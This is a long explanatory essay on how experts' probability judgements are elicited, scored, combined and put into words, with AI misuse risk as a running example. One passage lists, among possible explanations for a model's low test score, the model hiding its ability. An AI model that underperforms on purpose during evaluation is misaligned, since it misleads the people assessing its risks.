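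Both results lie between the experts' own estimates, which is wrong if each expert knows something that the other does not. Suppose two experts both start at 10%, and each then finds an independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 30%. Someone who knew both pieces would estimate about 62%. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a US intelligence forecasting tournament, allowed for this by making its combined forecasts more extreme. It also gave more weight to people who had forecast well before, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues report in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017).

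Experts on AI often read the same test reports and follow the same arguments. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that the standard use of IDEA treats experts' judgements as independent, so five people who all rely on one flawed test would count as five separate opinions. No formula for combining judgements suits every panel, and O'Hagan cites a result by the statistician Simon French that no fixed rule can meet even two reasonable requirements of consistency.

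### The Sheffield method and Cooke's weights

In the Sheffield method, the experts combine their views themselves. Four to eight of them usually meet in person, make private estimates and discuss them, much as in IDEA. The facilitator then asks the group what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion. O'Hagan, who helped develop the method, argues that this makes it clear whose belief the final figure represents, whereas an average may not be anyone's belief. He has never seen a group fail to agree.

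That record offers limited reassurance, since people can agree because they are tired or because one of them is persuasive. O'Hagan ran a workshop for the UK health department on how common long-term illnesses would be among people over 85 in 2035. The group put the chance of the rate rising by more than 4% at 20%, although four of the five experts had privately given at least 25%. He says they had reasons for the lower figure, but nobody wrote them down, so a reader cannot tell whether the discussion improved the estimate or merely made the group more confident.

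The statistician Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe how analysts mix these with the real questions, choosing calibration questions from the same field whose answers they know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. With ten calibration questions, about one true value should fall outside the expert's range. A well-calibrated expert would have three or more outside about 7% of the time by chance, but five or more only 0.2% of the time. The analyst turns this comparison into an accuracy score and multiplies it by a score for how narrow the ranges are. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

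Weighting experts by their answers to calibration questions can exclude most of a panel. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 calibration questions and only two received any weight. In 15 of 33 studies, one version of the method gave all the weight to a single expert. Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that the method did better than equal weighting in all but one of the 33. But that comparison used the same calibration questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours the method.

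For the hospital question, a company could base calibration questions on unpublished figures for recent ransomware attacks. Suitable questions about human extinction are much harder to think of. Knowing how many hospitals criminals attacked last month may have little to do with judging whether people will lose control of AI.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Scoring experts gives them a reason to say whatever earns the best score, so statisticians look for scoring rules under which experts expect to do best by stating what they believe. The Brier score is the best-known rule of this kind for events that either happen or do not. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it does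 not.

Suppose the true chance of an event is 10%. A forecaster's expected score is then 10% of the score if it happens plus 90% of the score if it does not:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.100 |

Someone who believes the chance is 10% does worse on average by exaggerating or understating the risk. For a true chance p and a forecast f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster controls only the second part, which is zero when f equals p. Squaring is essential because if the score were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, an honest 10% would have an expected score of 0.18, while a dishonest 0% would get a better score of 0.10.

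The Brier score is much less useful for telling very small probabilities apart. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error adds only about 0.00008 to the expected penalty, so it would take an enormous number of forecasts to notice. A logarithmic score penalises such errors more heavily, but it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about an event that then happens. Friedman and colleagues had to replace forecasts of 0% with 1% before they could use it.

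### The case for numbers

One of the main reasons to ask experts for numbers is that numerical forecasts can be scored. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told a June conference that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). An expert who uses it can claim to have been right whatever happens. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about risk models. If a model predicts that AI will increase cyber damage tenfold and the damage stays flat, its makers know it needs fixing, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. Tetlock added that well-known experts have little to gain from giving numbers, because they mostly risk losing status if they are wrong.

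Numbers also let people compare a risk with a fixed limit. Murray and colleagues cite US aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator could not enforce a limit of "very rarely" in the same way.

Even a rough probability can be enough for a cost-benefit decision. Suppose a safeguard costs €6 million a year and would halve the chance of the €500 million shutdown. It pays for itself if the chance without it is above 2.4%, because half of 2.4% of €500 million is €6 million. The invented panel's average of 3.5% is high enough to justify the safeguard. If the panel had only called the shutdown "unlikely", the company would have had to guess whether it meant more or less than 2.4%.

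Some philosophers and economists have objected that one-off events have no probability. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) traces this view to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. It also gives the usual reply, that every event is unique in some way and its probability depends on which other events one groups it with. Evidence is still needed to show whether experts can estimate such probabilities well.

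### How much accuracy does rounding lose?

If experts' exact numbers were meaningless, rounding them into a few broad categories would not make them less accurate. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

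The researchers calculated Brier scores for the original forecasts, then rounded each forecast to the middle of its category and recalculated the scores. With two categories, forecasts below 50% became 25% and those above 50% became 75%. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, so higher percentages mean a greater loss of accuracy. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers in each year.

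| Forecasters | Seven categories (official US intelligence scale) | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Even untrained people lost accuracy when the researchers rounded their forecasts, so their exact numbers contained some information. The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their original scores were so good. If someone gives an event a 2% chance and it does not happen, rounding the forecast to 25% worsens the score from 0.0004 to 0.0625. The superforecasters' median loss was still large, at 142%, when their forecasts were rounded to two categories.

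These results are strong evidence against using two or three categories, but weaker evidence against a well-designed scale with seven. On the official scale, which has narrower categories near 0% and 100%, the average loss was under 1%. Everyone in the study gave numbers, which the researchers then rounded, so the study did not directly compare people who used words with people who used numbers.

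These results should be applied to AI risk with caution, because the forecasters were volunteers rather than subject specialists and made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed. Many AI risks also fall within the lowest category, which on the official scale runs from 1% to 5%. A company using this scale could not tell the evaluator's 4% from a colleague's 1%, although the expected losses would be €20 million and €5 million. When the researchers rounded forecasts into seven equal categories, superforecasters lost a lot of accuracy on probabilities below about 14%. For forecasters as a whole, accuracy got worse on average but slightly better in the median case. Finer numbers for small risks are therefore most clearly useful when they come from people who forecast well.

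### False precision and ranges

Rounding is also a poor answer to the complaint that numbers look more exact than they are, because the error carries into later calculations. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, gives the example of rounding a 12% risk of famine to 10%, which makes everything calculated from it too low by a sixth. He recommends giving the exact estimate and how resilient it is, meaning how much it would be likely to change with more information. The evaluator could say "4%, but another month of testing could easily move me to 2% or 8%".

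A range, such as IDEA's lowest and highest estimates, also helps the company judge whether more research might change its decision. Here it might, because the invented panel's final range of 1% to 9% includes 2.4%, the probability at which the safeguard starts to pay for itself.

People tend to make their ranges too narrow. O'Hagan reports that in some studies, ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 65% of the time. He suspects that people think of a range that feels "very likely", whatever percentage they hear. In one small exercise, he asked people on his courses to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow airport, a trip that usually takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes.

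IDEA has a partial remedy for overconfidence when the question is about a quantity, such as how many hospitals criminals will attack. Experts choose a range and then say how sure they are that it contains the answer. If an expert's best guess is 8 and she is 60% sure of a range from 2 to 20, the analyst widens the range to 0 to 24 to represent 80% confidence. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which this method reduced overconfidence. The method does not work for the probability of a single event, because whether or not the event happens, the outcome can't show whether "1% to 9%" was right.

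Averaging ranges can also hide disagreement. Suppose the expert who said 1% gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and the one who said 50% gave a range of 30% to 70%. The average range is about 15% to 36%, which contains neither expert's best guess. A reader would think the panel was moderately unsure, when it had two confident members who strongly disagreed. Hemming and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the individual estimates next to the average.

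Ranges also leave out whatever the experts have not considered. Murray and colleagues say that their ranges cover experts' uncertainty about the average outcome but not the full spread of possible outcomes, so they probably understate the total risk where rare disasters cause most of the harm. In the hospital example, the whole panel may have assumed that criminals would use the model through the company's own service. The company's monitoring would be useless if someone stole the model and ran it elsewhere, and asking the same panel for wider ranges might not make anyone think of that possibility.

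## Do experts think in probabilities before anyone asks for them?

A protocol such as IDEA gets a probability from every expert on the panel, but people can produce a number on request without having had one in mind. If the evaluator already thought a hospital shutdown had a 4% chance, the protocol measures that belief, and another good protocol should give about the same number. If not, the protocol helped produce the number, and a different protocol might have led her to a different one.

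Fire officers mostly acted by recognising the kind of situation they were in, but they had very little time. Doctors deciding on a risky procedure have longer, and they can use percentages published in medical journals.

### Three lung specialists and one patient

Kuipers, Moskowitz and Kassirer (1988), in *Critical Decisions under Uncertainty*, gave three lung specialists a real patient's case. The patient was a 63-year-old man with pneumonia in both lungs and a blood disorder that weakened his defences against infection. Three days of antibiotics had not helped, though they covered every likely cause except a fungus. His doctors had held back the antifungal drug, amphotericin, because it had damaged his kidneys during an earlier infection.

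The specialists could recommend giving the drug straight away or doing a biopsy first, which means taking a piece of lung to look for fungus. An open biopsy, done under general anaesthetic, finds the fungus in 95% of patients who have it, but kills about 1.5% of patients this ill. An airway biopsy, in which a doctor passes a tube down the airways and takes a smaller sample, kills only about 0.2% but finds the fungus just 71.5% of the time. The specialists thought aloud as they worked through the case, and the researchers then cross-examined them.

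The researchers marked every phrase in the transcripts that described how likely something was. Categorical phrases put a likelihood in a rough class ("still very small"). Ordinal phrases compare one likelihood with another ("a safer procedure").

| Specialist | Categorical | Ordinal | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 19 | 12 |
| B | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 39 | 38 | 16 |

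Numbers made up about a sixth of the descriptions, and most of them came from one person. The specialists used these numbers as reference points. "Maybe a 70 - 80% chance" gave an approximate range, and "less than a half percent" gave an upper limit. Specialist B's only number came when B imagined the same patient with badly clotting blood. B put the chance that a biopsy would kill such a patient at "ten-fifteen percent" and the chance that the drug would at "a bit less than that", so B would give the drug without a biopsy. B compared two likelihoods here, but the researchers never saw anyone add or multiply them.

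Experts can make many judgements just by comparing options. An airway biopsy is less invasive than an open biopsy and needs no general anaesthetic. Both facts make it safer, so a doctor can rank the two risks without knowing the size of either. But an airway biopsy is more likely to miss the fungus, and whether the extra safety is worth the missed infections depends on how large each difference is.

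Three transcripts about one patient are not enough to support the conclusion of Kuipers and colleagues that subjective probabilities are not numbers at all, but descriptions built from categories, comparisons and landmarks. Transcripts record only what people put into words, and a specialist might have a finely graded sense of danger that affects her choices without her ever stating it as a number. Drivers, for example, judge gaps in traffic quite well without being able to state anyone's speed.

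### An option the specialists hardly considered

All three specialists first chose a biopsy over waiting, then chose the airway biopsy over the open one. None of them mentioned giving the drug without a biopsy while thinking aloud. When the researchers asked about that option, the specialists thought it was obviously wrong unless the patient was too ill for any biopsy.

Kuipers and colleagues also ran the calculation that decision analysis calls for, using figures from medical journals and consultants. They assumed a 20% chance that the cause was a fungus. With the drug, 44% of patients with fungal pneumonia survive, and without it none do. Of patients with other pneumonias, 60% survive, or 58% if they get the drug needlessly. The expected survival with the drug and no biopsy is therefore:

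0.20 × 44% + 0.80 × 58% = 55.2%

For the open biopsy, the calculation has to include deaths from the procedure and infections that it misses. It also includes a 1% false alarm rate, which lowers survival from other pneumonias very slightly, to 59.98%:

0.985 × (0.20 × 0.95 × 44% + 0.80 × 59.98%) ≈ 55.5%

The patient's own doctors had put the chance of a fungus higher, at 30% to 35%. The last column below repeats the calculation with 35%.

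| Plan | Survival if a fungus is 20% likely | Survival if a fungus is 35% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Open biopsy | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| Drug without a biopsy | 55.2% | 53.1% |
| Airway biopsy (the specialists' choice) | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| No change | 48.0% | 39.0% |

Kuipers and colleagues write that the drug alone becomes the best plan once the chance of a fungus passes 21%. The inputs they list give a threshold nearer 28%, but the patient's own doctors put the chance above both figures. The option the specialists dismissed was therefore about as good as an open biopsy, and better than their own choice by one to three patients in every hundred. The calculation slightly undervalues the specialists' choice, because it leaves out the open biopsy that two of them planned to do if the first biopsy found nothing and the patient got worse.

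The specialists seem to have reasoned that a doctor should find out what a patient has before giving a dangerous drug. This rule is sensible in most cases and easy to defend to a patient's family. But once the specialists had used it to choose a biopsy, they considered the dangers of biopsies only when comparing one kind with the other, and never went back to ask whether those dangers were a reason to skip the biopsy altogether. An interviewer who recorded their reasons would have obtained a clear and convincing account that left out a serious option. Asking about other options would have helped only partly, since the specialists rejected this one as soon as they heard it, and arithmetic was needed to show how close the choice was.

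The calculation has its own weakness, because the ranking of the two best plans depends on the chance of a fungus, which nobody knew well. A difference of 0.3 percentage points is too small to choose between them. A doctor could still learn from the calculation that the drug deserved serious thought.

### When the missing piece is not a probability

The specialists knew their options and what could go wrong, but people who have to act under uncertainty often know neither. Lipshitz and Strauss (1997), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, criticize the standard advice on decisions, which they call "reduce, quantify and plug". The advice is to reduce uncertainty by gathering information, quantify what remains as probabilities, and plug those into a formula for choosing.

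Researchers asked 102 students at an Israeli military staff college, most of them officers between captain and lieutenant colonel, to write about a decision they had made under uncertainty. The students wrote before the course began and were given no definition of uncertainty. The researchers counted any doubt that blocks or delays action as uncertainty, and found 122 cases to analyse.

In 54 cases, the writer did not properly understand the situation, because the information was ambiguous or events were new or changing fast. In 36, information was missing or unreliable. In the other 32, the writer was torn between options, usually because they looked equally good or equally bad.

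| How the officer coped | Poor understanding | Missing information | Conflicting options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced the doubt: gathered information, asked for advice or followed standard procedure | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| Filled the gap with an assumption, to be dropped if new evidence contradicted it | 13 | 12 | 2 |
| Prepared for things to go wrong | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Weighed pros and cons | 4 | 4 | 15 |
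| Suppressed the doubt: ignored it, followed a hunch or gambled | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The officers tended to choose a method that suited the kind of uncertainty they faced. For example, they mostly weighed pros and cons when options conflicted, and rarely when they did not understand the situation. None of the accounts mentioned putting a number on the uncertainty.

Lipshitz and Strauss argue that how people deal with uncertainty should depend on what kind it is, whereas the standard advice is based mainly on how much there is. They add that more information is often unavailable or misleading, and that in many fields nobody knows how to calculate a probability. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people made worse decisions when they estimated probabilities.

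Their criticism is most convincing when the expert understands the problem poorly. When the evaluator's model solved only 9 of 40 break-in exercises, she first had to work out what the score meant. A probability of misuse based on that score would have been precise but unreliable, because the test was broken. The blogger theviolethour makes a similar point about poker in *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*. Working out the odds of an opponent's hand helps a player who knows the game, but someone who has never heard of a deck of cards should start by asking about the rules. For the same reason, theviolethour distrusts forecasts of when AI will match human abilities if they aren't based on a detailed model of AI development.

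Defenders of numbers reply that people have to decide anyway, and that stating probabilities pushes them to reason more carefully. This is a good reply once someone has a list of possibilities. After the evaluator had thought of her three explanations (refusals, a model hiding its ability or a faulty test), rough odds could have helped her decide which to check first, but they would not have helped her think of the faulty test.

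The officers' accounts are modest evidence, because the officers chose their own stories and told them from memory. Lipshitz and Strauss accept that such reports reveal how people think about uncertainty rather than what happened. Suppressing a doubt is embarrassing to admit, so it was probably more common than the 14 reported cases suggest. Lipshitz and Strauss describe the officers' methods as adaptive, but they did not compare how the decisions turned out, so we can't tell whether officers who used probabilities would have done better.

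### Do words or numbers better predict what people do?

If people do not usually think in numbers, asking them for one may miss part of what they think. In *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty*, Windschitl and Wells (1996) compared verbal answers such as "very likely" with numerical ones such as "80% chance" in three experiments. In the first, the verbal answers were more sensitive to changes in the situation that affected people's sense of certainty. In the second, they better predicted which of several uncertain options people preferred, and in the third, what people said they would do. For example, participants rated how likely it was that they had really won a free television and video recorder, and later stated how many miles they would travel to check.

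Windschitl and Wells suggest that asking people for a number makes them reason deliberately and look for a rule, while asking for an answer in words lets them rely more on intuition. Since people often act on intuition, their verbal answers are a better guide to their actions.

However, intuition can respond to things that don't affect the odds. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, describes a raffle in which a person holds 22 tickets and other people hold 56. The person's chance of winning is 22/78, or about 28%, however the other tickets are divided. Yet people's verbal ratings and decisions, unlike their numerical estimates, depended on whether one rival held many of the 56 tickets or several rivals held similar numbers. The verbal ratings predicted decisions better than the numerical estimates did because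 the same error affected both the ratings and the decisions.

Whether the extra sensitivity is useful therefore depends on what the answer is for. A health agency that wants to know who will turn up for a vaccine should prefer the measure that predicts behaviour, even if it reflects people's mistakes. But a measure that repeats an expert's mistakes is of little use to a company that wants to know how likely a hospital shutdown is. Still, intuition sometimes picks up real information that fits no rule, as when the fire officer felt uneasy in the hot, quiet house. For most AI risks, nobody can show that a feeling is a bias by calculating the right answer, as anyone can in a raffle. A mismatch between an expert's number and her words is therefore best treated as a reason to ask more questions.

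The advantage of words may also come partly from what people have just read. Stuart and six colleagues, including Windschitl, told 909 online participants about an invented lung infection (Stuart et al., 2023). They rated their own risk in words and as a percentage, then answered questions about a vaccine and other precautions. The table gives the correlation between each rating and the intention to take precautions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

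| What participants read about their risk | Rating in words | Rating as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Only what raises or lowers it | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| The same, plus the average person's risk (8%) | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| A chart with a percentage for people like them | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Verbal answers had no real advantage over numerical ones among people who had seen no percentages. Stuart and colleagues think that people who had read a percentage stayed close to it, even when it did not match how vulnerable they felt. An AI expert who has just read a published estimate could easily do the same, which supports IDEA's practice of holding back most background material until after the first round.

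These participants were not experts on the disease. Windschitl points out that some people habitually think about uncertainty in numbers because of their training or work, and that a numerical question should distort their views less. Experienced forecasters probably belong to this group, but many AI engineers may not.

### Are probabilities found or constructed?

One view is that an expert constructs a probability while answering the question. Supporters often point to history. Wallsten (1986) reports the psychologist Alf Zimmer's argument that people normally handle uncertainty in words, because many languages had expressions for degrees of uncertainty long before mathematicians developed probability in the 17th century. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes related findings that logically equivalent ways of asking people what they want often produce different answers,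 which suggests that people partly construct their preferences as they respond. The same test applies to probabilities. If fair ways of asking an expert for a probability produce different answers, it is hard to maintain that the expert is simply reporting a number they already had in mind.

The opposing view goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. According to *The subjective theory*, Ramsey wrote his main paper on the subject in 1926, and de Finetti had worked out his own theory by April 1928. Ramsey wanted to measure belief, and took the strength of a belief to be roughly how far a person is prepared to act on it. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* explains that philosophers commonly read de Finetti as defining degrees of belief by how people bet or would bet.

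The textbook chapter *Probabilism* shows how the measurement works. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. To someone who is 80% sure of rain, the ticket is worth 80p on average, so buying it for 70p is a good deal. The highest price a person would pay therefore indicates how strongly she expects rain. If the evaluator would pay at most €4 for a ticket that pays €100 if there is a hospital shutdown, her probability is 4%, even if she has never thought of that figure, because it describes what she would do.

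On this account, neither the history of language nor the lung specialists' transcripts prove much, because people could have probabilities before anyone measured them, just as they had temperatures before anyone invented the thermometer. Choices that no single set of probabilities could explain would be a more serious problem. Windschitl looked for such choices by giving 372 students descriptions of two people. Sally was either a politician or a journalist, and her description fitted both jobs well. Pat was either a schoolteacher or a librarian, and his description fitted neither. Half the students could bet $5 on "Sally is a politician" or "Pat is a teacher", and the other half on "Sally is a journalist" or "Pat is a librarian".

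Sally is either a politician or a journalist, and Pat is either a teacher or a librarian, so each person's two probabilities add up to 100%. Anyone who thinks Sally is more likely to be a politician than Pat is to be a teacher must therefore think she is less likely to be a journalist than he is to be a librarian. Bets on Sally and Pat should have roughly balanced across the two halves, but 70.4% of the students who bet straight away chose Sally. They seem to have considered how well the named job fitted the person and neglected the alternative. Among students who had to estimate all four probabilities before betting, only 57.5% chose Sally. Among students whose estimates added up correctly, the share fell from 63.6% to exactly half.

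This is good evidence that asking for a probability can change the belief it is supposed to measure. But five experiments in Windschitl's 1996 dissertation, *Investigating people's uncertainty without changing it*, did not support the idea that estimating probabilities alters people's later judgements, decisions or bets. The effect may occur only in cases like Sally's, where the question forces people to consider an alternative they would otherwise ignore.

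A probability that someone constructs only when asked isn't necessarily worse than the hunch it replaces. The students who gave probabilities first bet more consistently because they had thought about both jobs. An expert who has to divide 100% between a shutdown and no shutdown may likewise remember reasons why the attack would fail.

Ramsey himself moved away from the idea that probabilities describe psychology. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to get the best expected result. On this reading, probabilities set a standard for consistent choices, and people can fall short of it. This view is easier to reconcile with the students' bets, but it no longer implies that an expert already has a number in mind for an elicitor to find.

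Bets are an awkward measure of belief because they also reflect the value of money to the bettor. If a shutdown would cost the evaluator her job, €100 would be worth more to her after a shutdown, and she might pay over €4 for the ticket while still thinking the chance was 4%. The method fails completely for human extinction because nobody could collect the winnings, so the ticket would be worthless even to someone who thought extinction almost certain.

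### Imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers and statisticians take a middle position, that people have degrees of belief but these need not be exact. They represent a belief by a range or set of probabilities, known as imprecise probabilities. For example, the evaluator might be willing to buy the €100 ticket for up to €2 and to sell it for €8 or more, but have no settled preference at prices in between. Her lower probability is then 2% and her upper probability 8%.

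An imprecise probability differs from the ranges that experts give in IDEA, which surround a best guess. The evaluator has no best guess, and pressing her for one would add something that was not part of her view. An imprecise probability also differs from the resilience that Lewis recommends reporting, because it describes how unsettled her opinion is now, not how much it might change with more testing.

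Imprecise probabilities fit the way the lung specialists talked, since most of their figures were ranges or limits, such as "about 5 to 7%" or "well over 90%". They also fit much of what is known about AI risk, where the evidence may rule out 0.1% and 50% without favouring 3% over 5%. But an expert who cannot choose between 3% and 5% may be just as unable to say why her range starts at 2% rather than 1.5%.

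Ranges can also leave a decision open. The safeguard discussed earlier pays for itself only if the chance of a shutdown is above 2.4%. The company would buy it if given a single probability of 4%, but a range of 2% to 8% includes values on both sides of 2.4%. The company then needs a further rule, such as acting on the highest probability in the range. Its choice of rule depends on how cautious it wants to be, which the evaluator cannot decide for it.

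## What is lost when words for likelihood become numbers?

Experts who talk through a case mostly describe likelihood in words, as the lung specialists did. Anyone using an interview in a calculation must therefore decide what number a word such as "unlikely" stands for.

Readers can assign very different percentages to the same expression of likelihood. In one survey, 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports saw sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", in which only that expression changed, and gave the percentage they took each one to mean. Heuer (1999) reports in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that they broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on other phrases. "Probable" could mean 30% to one officer and 80% to another, according to Hickman in *How Not To Predict The Future*.

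The survey comes from a 1977 handbook by Scott Barclay and colleagues, though Hickman credits it to Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates. Barclay and colleagues compared the officers' answers with ranges that Kent had proposed in 1964. *Perception of Probability Words*, an online history of such surveys, quotes the handbook's remark that the officers knew Kent's ranges but clearly were not using them.

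Kent's own evidence in *Words of Estimative Probability* came from his office, which warned in March 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds that meant. Kent had meant about 65%, much higher than the official had assumed. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

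Words can also cause a dispute between people who hardly disagree. Heuer argued for months with a colleague about whether a source was "probably" genuine or "probably" under enemy control. When they used numbers, each claimed only that he had at least a 51% chance of being right, and the argument stopped.

Some surveys have found more agreement. *Def of Estimative Expressions*, which covers 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, reports a satisfactory consensus on various uses of "likely" and "probable". *Perception of Probability Words* reports a 2019 online survey that asked 123 people, mostly students, about the NATO phrases. The middle half of their answers ran from 65% to 75% for "likely", and from 10% to 30% for "unlikely". Disagreement about words for low probabilities matters more for AI risk, because 30% is three times 10%, while 75% is only slightly more than 65%.

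### What a phrase carries besides a level

"There is a chance that criminals will get in" and "It is doubtful that criminals will get in" could both stand for 30%, but the first draws attention to the break-in and the second to its failure. Psychologists call this property directionality. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes a simple test, in which people are asked to continue the sentence with "because". A tennis player has "a chance" of winning because she is strong, but her win is "uncertain" because her opponent is skilful. The phrase therefore gives an interviewer a clue about the reasons the expert has in mind.

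Direction can also show whether someone has raised or lowered their estimate. People tend to call an event "probable" if they have raised their estimate from 30% to 60%, but "not certain" if they have lowered it from 90% to 60%. If a coder (the person who turns interview answers into data) records both as 60%, a reader can't tell that one expert has become more worried and the other less.

Phrases for likelihood also hint at what to do. In an experiment that Teigen describes, people advised a patient on whether to try a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all of those who read that there was "some possibility" it would help recommended it. Only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" it would help did so, although people take both phrases to mean about 30% to 35%. Of those who saw only a number, 58% recommended it. A coder who replaces either phrase with 33% removes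 a recommendation that the speaker may or may not have intended.

Choosing the right phrase can protect a speaker's reputation. Teigen (2025) recalls an experiment about two forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of the participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20, two-thirds of them thought the first forecaster had been more right. The first forecaster got more credit despite seeming to think the event less likely, because "possible" draws attention to the chance that it will happen.

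Tetlock complains that vague phrases let experts claim to have been right whatever happens. That is fair for "a distinct possibility", but less so for "unlikely", which suggests that the event won't happen. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, by Dhami and Mandel, reviews experiments in which forecasters who had called an event "unlikely" lost more credibility when it happened than forecasters who had given it a 20% chance.

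People also soften phrases about likelihood to be polite. Doctors may say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. An evaluator might do the same when she talks to the manager whose product she has tested. A coder who took her words literally when turning them into a number would understate her concern.

Listeners also tend to assign the same phrase a higher probability when the outcome is worse, and the word "risk" itself combines likelihood with harm. One health authority proposed calling any medical risk above 1% "high", but students and doctors took "high risk" to mean about 40% to 50%. In another experiment that Teigen cites, people who were told that a complication affected 2 patients in 1,000 thought it worse when it was described as a high risk than as a low one. An AI expert who speaks of a "high risk" of mass deaths may well mean 2%, which is high for a harm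 of that size.

Readers also interpret a phrase using their own belief about the event's base rate, or how common it is. Heuer imagines a report that there is "little chance" of a terrorist attack on the American embassy in Cairo. An ambassador who already puts the chance at 1% can read this as confirmation and do very little, while one who puts it at 25% can also read it as confirmation and take serious precautions. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why a coder who knows the subject well may be no more reliable than one who doesn't, since either can read their own base rate into the expert's phrase.

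### Do fixed tables solve the problem?

A shared table of words and numbers should remove much of this ambiguity. Kent proposed one with five levels, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). He left out "possible", reserving it for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues laughed at the idea. Others, whom Kent calls the "poets", objected that he was giving language a false precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. NATO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, have since adopted their own tables.

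*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested the NATO table on 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States. The table defines "unlikely" as 10% to 40% and "likely" as 60% to 90%. After seeing it, participants read an invented intelligence forecast that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or that half would die. The forecast gave the likelihood as a word, a range of numbers or both. Participants then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. The results below are for participants who saw the full table.

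| How the forecast gave the likelihood | Best estimates inside NATO's range | Answers of about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 39.9% | 37.2% |
| Word and numbers | 69.0% | 9.0% |
| Numbers only | 69.2% | 5.8% |

With words alone, the median estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", so many readers missed even the difference between the two words. Some of them probably used 50% to mean "I don't know". When Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who answered about 50%, both medians moved into the right range, but agreement was still worse with words than with numbers. Another group saw a version of the table that listed the words in order without numbers. Their best estimates were not significantly worse than those of people who saw the full table, which suggests that readers took little from the definitions.

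The experiment may exaggerate how poorly words convey likelihood. "It is likely that half of these civilians will survive" is an odd sentence, and the word "half" may have made people think of 50%. The participants were also members of the public who had only just been introduced to the table and could no longer see it while answering. The test of numbers was easier, since a reader who had just seen "10% - 40%" only had to pick a figure from that range, though about three in ten did not.

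Tests of the IPCC's table support the same conclusion. Dhami and Mandel report that putting the numerical range in brackets after each word raised agreement with the table from 28% to 54%. Earlier experiments had found that brackets work better than letting readers look the words up, and a study in 24 countries and 17 languages confirmed this. Researchers have also built tables from data on how people use the words, which improves agreement but leaves it far from complete.

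Writers also stray from the tables. IPCC authors often use "can" and "could", which their table does not define. The tables also tend to assume only two outcomes. Teigen points out that raffle players with one ticket each have an "even chance" of winning, but with many players that chance is far below 50%.

Numerical ranges in brackets create a further problem for anyone who codes interviews. The same range follows every "unlikely" in the report, whether the expert has studied the question for three weeks or an afternoon, but a reader may take "unlikely (10% - 40%)" for the expert's own range, like the lowest and highest estimates in IDEA.

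### Do words lose more than numbers do?

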